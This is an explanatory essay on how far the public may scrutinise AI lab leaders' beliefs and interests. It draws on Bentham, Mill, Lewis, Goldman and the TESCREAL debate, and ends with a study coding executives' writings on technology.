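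A leader's statements don't always predict what the company will do. Executives may say one thing and believe another, and colleagues or investors may overrule them. Their past decisions may be a better guide than their statements. A leader's beliefs also matter more when that leader has more control. Mark Zuckerberg's beliefs probably predict more about Meta, where he can outvote everyone else, than Dario Amodei's do about Anthropic, where he shares control with his co-founders. Koray Kavukcuoglu is far less well known than Demis Hassabis, but his views may now be more useful for predicting Google DeepMind's next release.

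The same reasoning applies to governments. If Congress required companies to get official approval before releasing a frontier model, the public would have less reason to study the executive's beliefs and more reason to study those of the official who gave the approval.

The most serious objection to this argument is that it threatens privacy of conscience. Almost any belief might help predict something. A leader's religion could affect how he thinks about death, and his upbringing could affect how he handles risk. If predictive value were enough to justify inquiry, no belief would be private, and members of unpopular faiths would face the most hostile questions. The US Constitution forbids religious tests even for public office.

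It is best to ask leaders about their decisions rather than their creeds. A journalist can ask an executive whether he would pause a dangerous model if his rivals didn't, and what evidence would change his mind. His answers give the public most of what it needs, and he can keep the source of his convictions private. If he chooses to defend a decision by appealing to a religious or philosophical doctrine, other people may fairly examine that doctrine, because he has made it part of his case.

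### The argument from epistemic power

1. Citizens of a democracy need to decide for themselves what to believe about public questions, and which questions deserve attention.
2. A person with far more influence over those decisions than his knowledge warrants can distort them unless others check what he says.
3. Some AI lab leaders have this kind of influence.
4. So citizens have good reason to check what those leaders say, including the assumptions behind it.

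Epistemic power is the ability to influence what other people believe and which questions they attend to. In *Celebrity, Democracy, and Epistemic Power* (2020), Archer, Cawston and colleagues add that it includes the ability to raise or lower other people's influence, for example by praising an expert or dismissing a newspaper as fake. They trace celebrities' epistemic power mainly to credibility and attention.

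Credibility becomes a problem when people trust speakers more than their knowledge justifies. The evidence that this happens with celebrities is mixed. In one survey that Archer and colleagues cite, 24 percent of parents gave some credibility to what celebrities said about vaccine safety, though only 2 percent gave it a lot of credibility. A review of many advertising experiments found that celebrity endorsements improved people's attitudes to products but had no effect, on average, on their intentions.

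Attention can give someone influence even if hardly anyone trusts him. Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, got his manifesto against technology published by threatening to keep bombing until a major newspaper printed it. This can't have made many people think him more credible, but it put his ideas in front of readers already inclined to agree. AI lab leaders get attention lawfully, but since so many Americans distrust them, their epistemic power probably comes more from attention than from credibility.

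The comparison with celebrities is imperfect. Archer and colleagues use "celebrity" for people who get a great deal of attention on subjects unrelated to their career, talent or expertise, and they accept that experts deserve extra influence within their own fields. People have good reason to listen when Hassabis explains what an AI model can do, but his work gives him much less authority on how a country should tax wealth or share out income if AI replaces many jobs. The argument is therefore strongest when a leader speaks outside his expertise. Within his field, people have a different reason for caution, because he may stand to gain from what he says.

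Criticizing a leader can also add to the influence that critics want to check. Archer and colleagues point out that disputing a celebrity's remarks brings the celebrity more attention, and that even experts who respond let the celebrity choose the subject. Senator Bernie Moreno's letter to Amodei may have led some people to read the remarks he objected to. Critics can reduce this effect by focusing on the claim and bringing in people who know the subject, instead of writing another profile of the executive.

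The harm done by unequal epistemic power depends partly on the purpose of democracy. If the purpose is to let citizens reason together as equals, it is a serious problem when a few people have far more influence than everyone else. Other theories of democracy give political elites a larger role and expect less of ordinary citizens. Archer and Cawston (2021) argue in *Celebrity Politics and Democratic Elitism* that celebrity influence can help support a democracy of this kind, though it also brings risks.

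Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue in *Introduction for the special issue of “Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power”* that the wealth, power and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. They conclude that shaping discussion of the AI industry "is itself a form of power", and that people within computer science can't name that power.

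Their claim about academic publishing doesn't show that the same people control what newspapers print or what Congress debates. In fact, politicians from both parties complained openly about AI executives in 2026. But if researchers hold back, the public loses some of the people best able to tell it when an executive is wrong. Like everyone who writes about AI policy, Burrell and Metcalf are also trying to shape the discussion. They have much less money and attention than the executives, but readers should test their claims in the same way.

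Lindblom had a similar worry about business in general. He thought that companies might help form the opinions by which voters judge companies, so that public approval would prove little. Mobil Oil paid for an advertisement in The New York Times attacking his argument, according to a 1978 review of his book in The New York Review of Books. The advertisement's arguments may have been good, and readers could judge them, but few professors could have afforded the same space to reply.

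### What the law says about entering a public controversy

American defamation law is a useful comparison because courts applying it must also decide how much criticism a prominent private person has to put up with. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer who had sued a publisher for false statements about him, was a public figure. A public figure can win damages only with clear and convincing proof that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true, while a private person needs to prove less.

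The court gave two reasons for treating public figures differently. They usually have better access to the media, so they can answer false statements more easily. More importantly, most of them have chosen a prominent role in public affairs. Many have entered a particular controversy to influence its outcome, and so they "invite attention and comment". An executive who publishes a plan for regulating superintelligence and promotes it in Washington fits that description well.

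*Gertz* is only an analogy here, because the case was about who should bear the harm from false statements. It doesn't oblige anyone to explain their philosophy or answer a senator's letter. It also doesn't excuse careless criticism, since the court found no constitutional value in false statements of fact.

The decision also limits when someone counts as a public figure. A few people are so famous or powerful that they are public figures for all purposes, but most public figures have that status only on the issues they have tried to influence. The court warned against treating someone as a public personality "for all aspects of his life" without clear evidence of general fame and deep involvement in society's affairs. It ruled that Gertz was not a public figure. He had written books and served on civic committees, but he had never discussed the litigation at issue with the press, and none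 of the prospective jurors had heard of him.

### Which beliefs stay private

The argument from power covers the beliefs a leader relied on to make a decision that seriously affects other people. If Altman decides that a model's benefits justify its dangers, the public can ask how he reached that conclusion, but it is not entitled to hear about convictions that played no part in his decision.

The argument from discretion covers more, because it includes beliefs that a leader hasn't acted on yet. His views on whether rivals would join a pause, or on how much the interests of future generations count, could affect what he does next year. The argument excludes beliefs that wouldn't affect any decision he controls, which for most leaders include nearly all their beliefs about faith, family and taste. It also no longer applies once a leader gives up control, even if he remains rich and famous.

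The argument from epistemic power covers only what a leader says in public and the assumptions his statements depend on. An executive who never comments on immigration can keep his opinion of it to himself. Musk comments on many subjects to a very large audience, so he has kept much less of his thinking private than Liang Wenfeng, the little-known founder of DeepSeek.

The hardest case is a very important belief that the leader has never mentioned. Suppose an executive privately thinks it would be no great loss if AI systems eventually replaced humanity. The argument from discretion implies that the public has a strong interest in knowing this. Journalists may ask him about it and draw conclusions from his decisions or from a refusal to answer. But none of the three arguments justifies an official forcing him to answer, or anyone treating a rumour about his beliefs as his own statement.

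## Why should ideas be judged on their merits instead?

Knowing an AI lab leader's beliefs and interests may help people predict his decisions, but it can't show whether what he says is true. If Sam Altman says that AI will speed up the discovery of new drugs, whether he is right depends on chemistry, clinical trials and software, just as it would if a penniless student had said it. Opponents of political scrutiny add that talking about Altman's fortune gives critics an easy way to avoid discussing his claim about drugs.

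People who warn about AI's risks use the same defence. In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on rich donors to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. In the Fortune article *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Eva Roytburg (2025) reports a reply from Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement. He said that AI poses very serious risks, and that the agreement of some wealthy people "isn't an argument against it". If he is right, wealth doesn't discredit a donor's warning about AI or an executive's hopeful prediction.

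### Attacks on the speaker or the source

An ad hominem is a reply that addresses the person making a claim instead of the claim itself. In the abusive form, the critic attacks the speaker's character or intelligence. For example, some critics call effective altruism a cult. Using this as a reason to ignore warnings about AI is an abusive ad hominem, since the accusation doesn't show that AI is safe.

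A circumstantial ad hominem argument points to the speaker's situation, usually what he stands to gain. Wimbish and Dayen's suggestion that heavy spending might explain an AI slowdown is an example. The suggestion may be true, and it becomes a fallacy only if someone concludes from it that a slowdown would be a mistake, since a slowdown could both save Anthropic money and protect the public.

Guilt by association transfers blame from one person to another. Among the donors Sacks named was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was convicted of fraud. His crimes are a strong reason to doubt what he says about where customers' money went, but they have no bearing on whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. Some researchers think it could, and his past donations to their cause don't make them wrong.

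The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating an idea's origin as proof that it is true or false. An example is dismissing the fear that AI could turn against people because the fear comes from science fiction. Robots wipe out humanity in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, but Jules Verne also wrote about three men travelling around the Moon about a century before three astronauts did so. People can make the same mistake in an idea's favour, as when they accept a forecast because it came from a famous laboratory.

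Many remarks about a speaker are not fallacies. Ro Khanna complained about who should make decisions, and facts about billionaires are relevant to that question. A reporter who mentions Dario Amodei's shares in Anthropic hasn't argued that his views are false.

### Bentham on the measure and the man

The English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham thought politicians used personal attacks to block reforms they couldn't defeat in open argument. He wrote *The Book of Fallacies* (1824) to make such attacks less effective. The book criticizes a debating manual by William Gerard Hamilton, who had sat in Parliament for over forty years. Hamilton advised speakers to "wound the opponent" when their cause and party were both bad.

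Bentham listed six attacks of this kind. A speaker could accuse a measure's supporter of secretly planning something bad, having a bad character or a bad motive, being inconsistent, keeping suspicious company, or sharing a name with a group that had done wrong in the past. All six "draw aside attention from the measure to the man". They get weaker down the list because each later one serves mainly as evidence for an earlier one. A man's friends are supposed to reveal his character, and his character a hidden plan, but even the hidden plan is separate from the measure under debate.

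Bentham argued that such attacks work almost as well against the best measures as against the worst. The House of Commons had 658 members, so at least one scoundrel was likely to support any good proposal. Someone who always opposes the scoundrel lets him decide their position: "you miss the harbour, because he has steered into it." If Elon Musk endorsed a bill to require outside testing of frontier models, a senator who voted against it only because she distrusts him would be letting him decide her vote.

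Bentham set a high standard for attacks based on a person's connections. The critic has to show that the associate is bad, that the connection exists, and that it will lead the person to support harmful measures he would otherwise have opposed. The first is easy to show with Bankman-Fried, but the third is much harder, because a critic would have to show that his money changed a research group's conclusions, and the group may have received the money because it had already reached them.

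Bentham was even more forgiving about motives. He thought no motive was bad in itself, and that a good measure was all the better if its author profited from it, because the public's advantage is made up of the advantages of individuals. By this reasoning, a testing law that protected hospitals from cyberattacks would be no worse if it also won Anthropic some customers. But Bentham assumed that people already knew the measure was good. When they don't, knowing that its author will profit may be a useful warning.

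Bentham applied the same rule to praise. Defenders of the government used to say that a new safeguard was unnecessary because ministers were honest and able. Bentham answered that a lawmaker should assume that anyone holding a public trust will abuse it in every way that could profit him. AI executives don't hold public office, but their supporters can make a similar argument. Sacks came close to making it when he cited Anthropic's caution with Mythos to oppose government approval of new models. Judging ideas strictly on their merits therefore restricts the leaders too. They can't ask for lighter regulation because one of them won a Nobel Prize or because several have promised to give most of their shares away.

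Bentham also took a personal attack as some evidence that the attacker had no better argument. This is itself an inference about the speaker, and not a very reliable one, since critics with good arguments sometimes prefer insults.

### Hearing from people who believe it

John Stuart Mill gave a different reason for listening to people with something at stake. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people need to hear an opposing view from those who believe it and will defend it in earnest. If they learn it only from their own teachers, who present it along with refutations, they won't hear it in its most plausible and persuasive form.

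Many of the people who most sincerely expect AI to do enormous good have gone to work on it, and they often own shares in the companies building it. Many of those who fear it most work for groups that depend on worried donors. If the public ignored everyone with a financial interest, it would lose many of the best advocates on both sides.

Mill also thought the worst offence in a controversy was to brand opponents as bad and immoral. He worried most about unpopular opinions, because abuse from the majority frightens people out of expressing them. Musk, who owns a social network, hardly needs that protection. Mill's argument is a reason for the public to hear Musk's case from Musk, but not to hear it more often than anyone else's or to spare him hard questions.

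C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, objected to explaining why someone is wrong before showing that they are wrong. He imagined a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. If you suspect wishful thinking, Lewis writes, the only way to find out whether the man is right is to "work through the sum yourself", not to study his psychology (reprinted in Futility Closet, 2023). If the sum is wrong, the man's wishes may then help to explain why.

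Lewis called the opposite habit Bulverism, after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. As a small boy, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that his father says so because he is a man. If an executive predicts that AI will eliminate many office jobs, a critic can easily do the same by answering that the executive is trying to make his product sound powerful. The critic may be right about why the executive made the prediction, but still hasn't looked at hiring figures or at what the product can do.

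In a passage that a reader quotes on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis also argued that all beliefs have causes, and that a reason is a special kind of cause. The Bulverist unfairly treats his opponent's beliefs as having only ordinary causes, while assuming that his own rest on reasons. Critics of AI companies have interests too. A senator may raise money from voters' fears, and a newspaper may be suing an AI company over its articles. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that even experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If a possible bias were enough to dismiss a speaker, we would have to dismiss everyone.

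### When the hearer can't do the sum

Lewis's advice to check the claim itself works only if the doubter can see the evidence. When an AI company says that every attempt to make its unreleased model design a pathogen failed, people outside the company usually can't see the tests, so they can't check the claim themselves. They can only believe the company, doubt it or suspend judgement.

Samuel Johnson, the critic and dictionary-maker, held that a good argument deserves attention even from a paid speaker. In *The Life of Samuel Johnson, LL.D*, James Boswell records a party on 30 May 1784 at which Sir James Johnston said that he ignored lawyers who spoke before the House of Commons, because their clients paid them to speak. "Nay, Sir, argument is argument," Johnson replied, though he allowed that a listener may disregard testimony he knows was bought.

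Johnson, crediting Francis Bacon, compared testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which hits equally hard even if a child shoots it. The archer's strength corresponds to whatever makes a speaker worth believing, such as his honesty and his chance to know the facts. So an executive's shares are relevant to his account of tests that nobody else has seen, but not to a proof that he writes out in full.

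In practice, arguments and testimony are often hard to separate, because an argument's premises can include testimony. An executive might argue that his model is safe to release because it passed the company's tests, and any model that passes them is safe. The argument is valid, but its first premise is testimony, and few outsiders know enough about the tests to judge the second. Adelstein's defence of AI-risk concern also relies partly on testimony. Besides saying that wealthy supporters don't discredit the concern, he told Roytburg that even AI developers see a few-percent chance of human extinction. That appeals to the developers' judgement, so a listener can fairly ask how they reached the figure and whether they gain by making AI sound powerful.

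A speaker can also mislead with good arguments by leaving out those on the other side. Johnson's lawyers had opponents who would supply what they omitted, but an executive on a podcast often has none. A listener who checks every step of his argument may still never learn what he left out.

Bentham himself accepted that a speaker's interests can matter. The book in which he condemns personal attacks begins with a long discussion of authority, meaning the use of someone's opinion as evidence. He saw nothing wrong with relying on experts in subjects such as medicine or astronomy when the audience couldn't judge the arguments. He considered it a fallacy to cite an authority instead of giving reasons the audience could have followed.

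Where people do have to rely on an opinion, Bentham thought its weight depended on four things:

- how well informed the person is;
- how honest he is;
- how closely his opinion relates to the question;
- how accurately others have passed it on.

People who know a subject well can still be untrustworthy on it if they have what Bentham called a sinister interest, one opposed to the public's. One of his examples was lawyers' opinions on how courts should work. Lawyers knew more about the subject than anyone, but they earned more when lawsuits were slow and expensive, so their knowledge gave the public no reason to trust them on it. Bentham even treated such an opinion as evidence for the opposite view. This is too strong, because if a lawyer would defend the courts whatever the facts were, his listeners learn nothing either way from his defense. Bentham's view that people deserve extra belief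 when they speak against their own interest is more plausible.

He also doubted the opinions of the rich and powerful. They can afford to find out almost anything, but the more a person has, the less reason he has to make the effort. Professionals have a stronger motive to find out the truth, since their living depends on being right. AI lab leaders are professionals in their own field, but outside it they are in the same position as other rich people. Even in their own field, they may have a strong motive to know the truth without having one to tell it.

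Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who studied everyday argument, made a similar distinction. He held that pointing out bias can be reasonable when it raises doubt about whether someone has considered both sides fairly. The critic needs evidence of the bias, and the charge justifies asking more questions and giving the speaker's word less credit, but not concluding that he is wrong. Walton also thought that one-sidedness is acceptable when everyone expects it, as with a lawyer in court or a salesman in a shop, and does more harm when an advocate poses as a neutral adviser. An AI executive who asks senators for a particular law is openly an advocate, but if he appears at a hearing to explain the technology, the senators may forget that he is one.

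### How non-experts can judge experts

Judging ideas on their merits can be difficult even when the company publishes its reasons. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can't tell whether many of their statements are true, and often can't tell how well the evidence supports the conclusion. For most voters, a technical argument about whether a safety test can detect a deceptive model is hardly easier to check than plain testimony.

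Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that a novice can use instead:

- the arguments the experts give, including how well each answers the other;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what other experts think of their competence, including their credentials;
- their interests and biases;
- their past record of being right.

The Parliament of Australia's guide *Expertise and public policy* gives policymakers a very similar list. It describes the items as everyday social judgements that people can use to decide whom to believe when they can't assess the claims themselves.

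The first kind of evidence lets listeners judge ideas partly on their merits. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, a listener has some reason to trust the first, even without understanding all the answers. But Goldman warns that a practised debater can seem better informed than he is. This warning applies to AI executives, who get a lot of practice answering objections.

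Counting experts can also overstate the evidence for a claim. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's opinion, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. An extra expert's agreement is new evidence only if she would be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If five executives repeat an estimate they all took from one laboratory's report, their statements amount to roughly one opinion.

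Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. A prediction that only experts can assess today may become one that anyone can check later. His example is a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in 2130, which people there will be able to confirm by looking up. AI leaders make many forecasts, so the public can build a record of who was right, but only if the claims are precise. Hassabis's statement that artificial general intelligence is close at hand gives no date, and people disagree about what would count as reaching it.

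Elizabeth Anderson (2011) argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that judging the speaker in these ways may be necessary for democracy. Laws often depend on science that most citizens can't assess. Anderson thinks such laws can still be democratically legitimate if citizens can reliably identify trustworthy experts and find out what they agree on. She develops criteria for doing this, applies them to global warming, and finds that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily use them. Even so, surveys showed American public opinion lagging behind the scientific consensus, so people don't always use the methods available to them. Some philosophers also doubt that the task is so easy, because applying the criteria well can itself take expertise.

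AI is a harder case than global warming because experts disagree widely about its dangers, and many of the best informed work for AI companies or own shares in them. Alexander Guerrero asks in *Living with Ignorance* what people should do when every available expert may be biased, or when they can't tell which ones are. In that situation, people can't tell who is right by comparing motives. Experts whom the companies don't pay would help more, provided they could see the evidence.

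### Deciding what to check first

Even strong evidence that a source is biased doesn't prove that a particular claim is false. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A doctor who reads a favourable company study can't infer from these figures that the drug doesn't work, because the companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs. But if she has time to examine only a few studies closely, she has good reason to start with the company-sponsored ones.

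Motive can guide a check on AI companies in the same way. Suppose a Senate aide has one day to examine an executive's written evidence, which makes three claims. The first is that the executive's company has a model already on sale that got a certain score on a public test. The second is that the company's staff found no way to make its next model help with a cyberattack. The third is that a 90-day government review would make the United States lose its lead over China.

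The executive gains if senators believe any of the three claims, but the aide shouldn't treat them alike. Anyone with access to the model can check the first by repeating the public test, so lying about it would be risky. The second needs her attention most, because it is testimony about something outsiders can't see, and a mistake could be dangerous. She could ask for the test records, or ask whether the government's testers have tried the model. The third is an argument that includes a forecast. She can ask how large the lead is now, how the executive measured it, and why a shorter review wouldn't have the same effect.

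If outside testers try the next model and get the same result as the company, she no longer has much reason to doubt the claim because of the executive's shares. If they find a weakness, she can tell the senators that the claim was wrong without mentioning his shares. She would need to be just as cautious with a safety group that cited confidential reports from the company's employees, especially if the group was using the story to raise money.

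## Which philosophies have influenced AI leaders, and do they explain what the leaders do?

Knowing a leader's philosophy helps people predict his decisions only if it affects what he does. The best-known argument that it does comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who works on bias in algorithms, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. In April 2024 they published a paper in the journal *First Monday* about the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They argued that seven overlapping ideologies drive the race, and named the group TESCREAL after the initials:

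- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to greatly extend their lives and abilities.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. It began in the late 1980s and had libertarian politics.
- Singularitarianism holds that self-improving AI will soon far surpass human intelligence, and that people should help this happen.
- Cosmism looks forward to a time when humanity's descendants, many of them digital, spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
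- Rationalism is a community devoted to better reasoning. It grew up around LessWrong, a web forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009.
- Effective altruism is the movement whose rich donors David Sacks blamed for public distrust of AI.
- Longtermism holds that effects on the long-run future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

The acronym began as a way to save space, as Torres explains in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Gebru. Some of the people they were writing about, such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, had ties to so many of these movements that listing every movement each time became unmanageable.

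Gebru and Torres claim that the seven ideologies descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their history. The first eugenicists, following Francis Galton, wanted people with traits they admired to have more children and people they considered unfit to have none. In the 1990s a second wave hoped that genetic engineering could improve people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to an outline of the paper by Globaia.

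The paper also argues that the old prejudices survive. Leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whom Torres calls a racist. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, said the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a scoring system that took points away from people with average IQs.

It would be a genetic fallacy to conclude that AGI is dangerous or wrong because the idea descends from eugenics. Prejudice among the people building AI today would matter more, since it could affect whom their products serve and whom they harm. Gebru and Torres's main argument about safety doesn't depend on this history. In their paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific use but can't properly test one with no defined use.

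Gebru and Torres used the writings of prominent figures, reports about who funded whom, and histories of the movements to connect the ideologies with the AGI race. They name eight current and former billionaires who hold these views or share the vision of a technological utopia, and say the eight have together put tens of billions of dollars into the movement. Only two of the eight, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, lead AI companies. The others are investors and donors, including Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Sam Bankman-Fried.

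Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these beliefs. In a later encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres describes the paper as claiming that the race "emerged out of" the movement. A claim about how a race started is easier to support than one about why it continues. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which adopts the thesis, makes the bolder claim that fear of an AI apocalypse still drives members of the movement to try to build AGI first.

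### Shared premises and opposite conclusions

The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees that the label can help outsiders. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to other stars. Brennan compares these premises to the ones Republicans and Democrats share, such as the belief that citizens should choose their leaders by voting. A medieval peasant would need someone to explain these shared beliefs to understand American politics.

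But people can share these beliefs and still disagree about AI, just as Americans who believe in voting can belong to different parties. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks delay will kill people whom AI could have saved. Brennan also complains that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideologies as if they accepted them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle space, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies.

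Torres denies having made that mistake, and says that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare don't count as TESCREALists. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres argues of Yudkowsky and Andreessen that "family disputes can be vicious" even when the relatives agree about almost everything else. Torres also includes effective accelerationism (e/acc) in TESCREAL. This movement for fast and unregulated AI development arose partly to mock effective altruism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes Torres's view that the two movements' visions of the future are "more or less identical".

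This reply makes the label less useful for predicting decisions. If a call to stop AI research and a call to speed it up both fit the ideology, knowing that a leader accepts the ideology doesn't show which he will support.

In the Truthdig conversation, Torres says the two camps differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Brennan similarly thinks many of Torres's own disagreements with longtermists are about facts. Brennan writes that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it," because people who expect AI to threaten humanity within 30 years will worry about AI, while people who don't will worry more about climate change.

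That goes too far, as another of Brennan's examples shows. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one in a thousand chance that climate change will cause human extinction. Brennan says that someone who isn't a longtermist might respond by giving climate change a bit more priority, while a longtermist should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Both accept the same estimate, so their different responses come from their philosophy.

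Brennan has since questioned whether Andreessen shares the premises. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people who worry about AI safety think it could kill everyone or make them immortal. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, objected that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that the concept is new, that more people are using it, and that a movement so dangerous justifies some anger, but this does not address Lazar's point about the other strands. Neither Torres nor Brennan is a detached observer, since Torres is a self-described "ardent apostate" from the movement and Brennan has friends who work at Anthropic.

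### What the leaders have read, praised and done

Only an action shows that an idea has affected the company. A leader may read a writer without agreeing with him, or praise an idea and never act on it, but critics often treat both as influence.

Altman has said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to Religion News Service. Yudkowsky now argues that nobody should build superintelligent AI, so Altman seems to have accepted his premise that AGI matters enormously but not his conclusion. Altman has also invested tens of millions of dollars in longevity research and suggested that humans will be the first species to design their own descendants. Transhumanism would explain the investments, but so would an ordinary wish to live longer or make money.

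Anthropic has much closer ties to effective altruism. Many of its founders and some of its early backers had links to the movement. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's largest funders. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky joined Anthropic's technical staff that January. Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company".

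Daniela Amodei disagrees. She told Wired that she doesn't identify with the term effective altruism, and compared the connection to sharing some of a political ideology without having a political affiliation. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement wasn't a theme there. These denials are weak evidence because Bankman-Fried's fraud gave executives good reason to distance themselves publicly from effective altruism, but they don't show that the connection is stronger than the two women say. Daniela's brother, Dario Amodei, has also kept his distance from the opposite camp, the accelerationists. He said in 2025 that Anthropic often explained AI's benefits better than people "who call themselves optimists or accelerationists", as Fortune (2025) reported.

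Musk has called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". The word "match" suggests that he held the philosophy before he came across the name. He founded SpaceX in 2002 and philosophers coined "longtermism" in 2017, so the movement can't be the reason he wants to settle Mars. He may have picked up similar ideas earlier, since people were writing about the risk of human extinction long before the term existed.

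Andreessen influences AI companies without running one. He has often posted "e/acc" on Twitter, and for a while his profile there described him as a "TESCREAList", according to Truthdig's *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (2023). Critics invented that word, so he may have been mocking them. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* he wrote that if slowing AI down leads to deaths it could have prevented, those deaths are "a form of murder". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats this as a longtermist argument. But Andreessen's examples are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, which kill people now, so someone who cared nothing about the distant future could make the same argument.

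The manifesto also provides the clearest link to libertarian and anti-democratic writers. It ends with a list of people to read, including the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek and Nick Land, a British philosopher who rejects democracy. The list also includes Bertrand Russell, who was a socialist, so Andreessen can't agree with everyone on it. His donations against AI regulation fit Hayek's economics, but they also fit his interests as an investor in AI companies.

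Science fiction is an even poorer guide to what the leaders do. Musk named two of SpaceX's landing ships after spaceships in Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, and Dario Amodei discusses the same book in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Yet Amodei gave money to Public First, while Musk reportedly complained to Trump about the AI testing order.

There is much less public evidence about what Mark Zuckerberg and Liang Wenfeng have read or believe, but their companies, Meta and DeepSeek, are also competing to build AGI. If both companies would compete without the influence of any of the seven ideologies, the ideologies aren't necessary to explain the competition.

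### How seven of them write about technology

Biographies and isolated quotations make it easy to pick only the evidence that fits. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, tried to avoid this by choosing texts according to fixed rules and coding them sentence by sentence. He was looking for a different set of beliefs from TESCREAL. By the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine" he means excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve social problems. It has four parts:

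- seeing social problems mainly as technical ones;
- looking for a single fix;
- assuming that technology is better than other remedies;
- having an almost religious faith in what it can do.

Pérez-Urbina, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, began with 19 people: the heads and technology chiefs of the leading generative AI companies and of Nvidia, partners at large venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Musk and Zuckerberg. In March 2025 he searched for book chapters, opinion articles and blog posts of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017 about technology's effects on society, and found 32.

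He then ranked the authors by how much they had written and on how many different dates, and kept the seven most active. They were Altman, Dario Amodei, Andreessen, Google's Sundar Pichai, Microsoft AI's Mustafa Suleyman, and the venture capitalists Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. He chose two texts by each, giving priority first to different types of text, then to texts about AI, then to longer ones. The 14 texts date from 2017 to 2025.

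Each relevant sentence received one or more codes. "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind," for example, counts both as a claim that technology drives progress and as a utopian prediction. Other codes record how an author responds to worries about AI, such as by admitting a risk, dismissing it, or proposing a technical or non-technical solution. Pérez-Urbina counted the codes per thousand words, gave the ones he considered more central double weight, and added them into a total for the doctrine (*P*) and a total against it (*A*). He calculated two scores from these totals:

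- adherence = *P* − *A*
- balance = the smaller of *P* and *A*, divided by *P* + *A*

Suppose a 2,000-word article has six sentences with a double-weight code and four with a single-weight code, all in favour of the doctrine. That is three and two per thousand words, for a weighted total of 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. If its responses to critics add 2, *P* is 10. If *A* is 5, adherence is 5 and balance is 5/15, or about 0.33. A balance of zero means the text is completely one-sided, and 0.5 means *P* and *A* are equal.

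The typical text moderately favoured the doctrine and was fairly one-sided, but the authors varied widely. Both of Andreessen's texts were extremely one-sided in support of it. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* also scored very high, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were strongly against the doctrine. Taneja's 2022 chapter was almost evenly balanced. Pérez-Urbina put Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and a 2024 article by Suleyman in a category he calls benign techno-optimism. Both authors express high hopes for AI in these texts, but they also say that progress isn't automatic and depends on governments and other institutions.

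Ten of the 14 texts described a utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. Thirteen acknowledged that AI has risks, but each went on to manage, justify or resolve the concern in technology's favour. Only Andreessen's manifesto acknowledged no risks.

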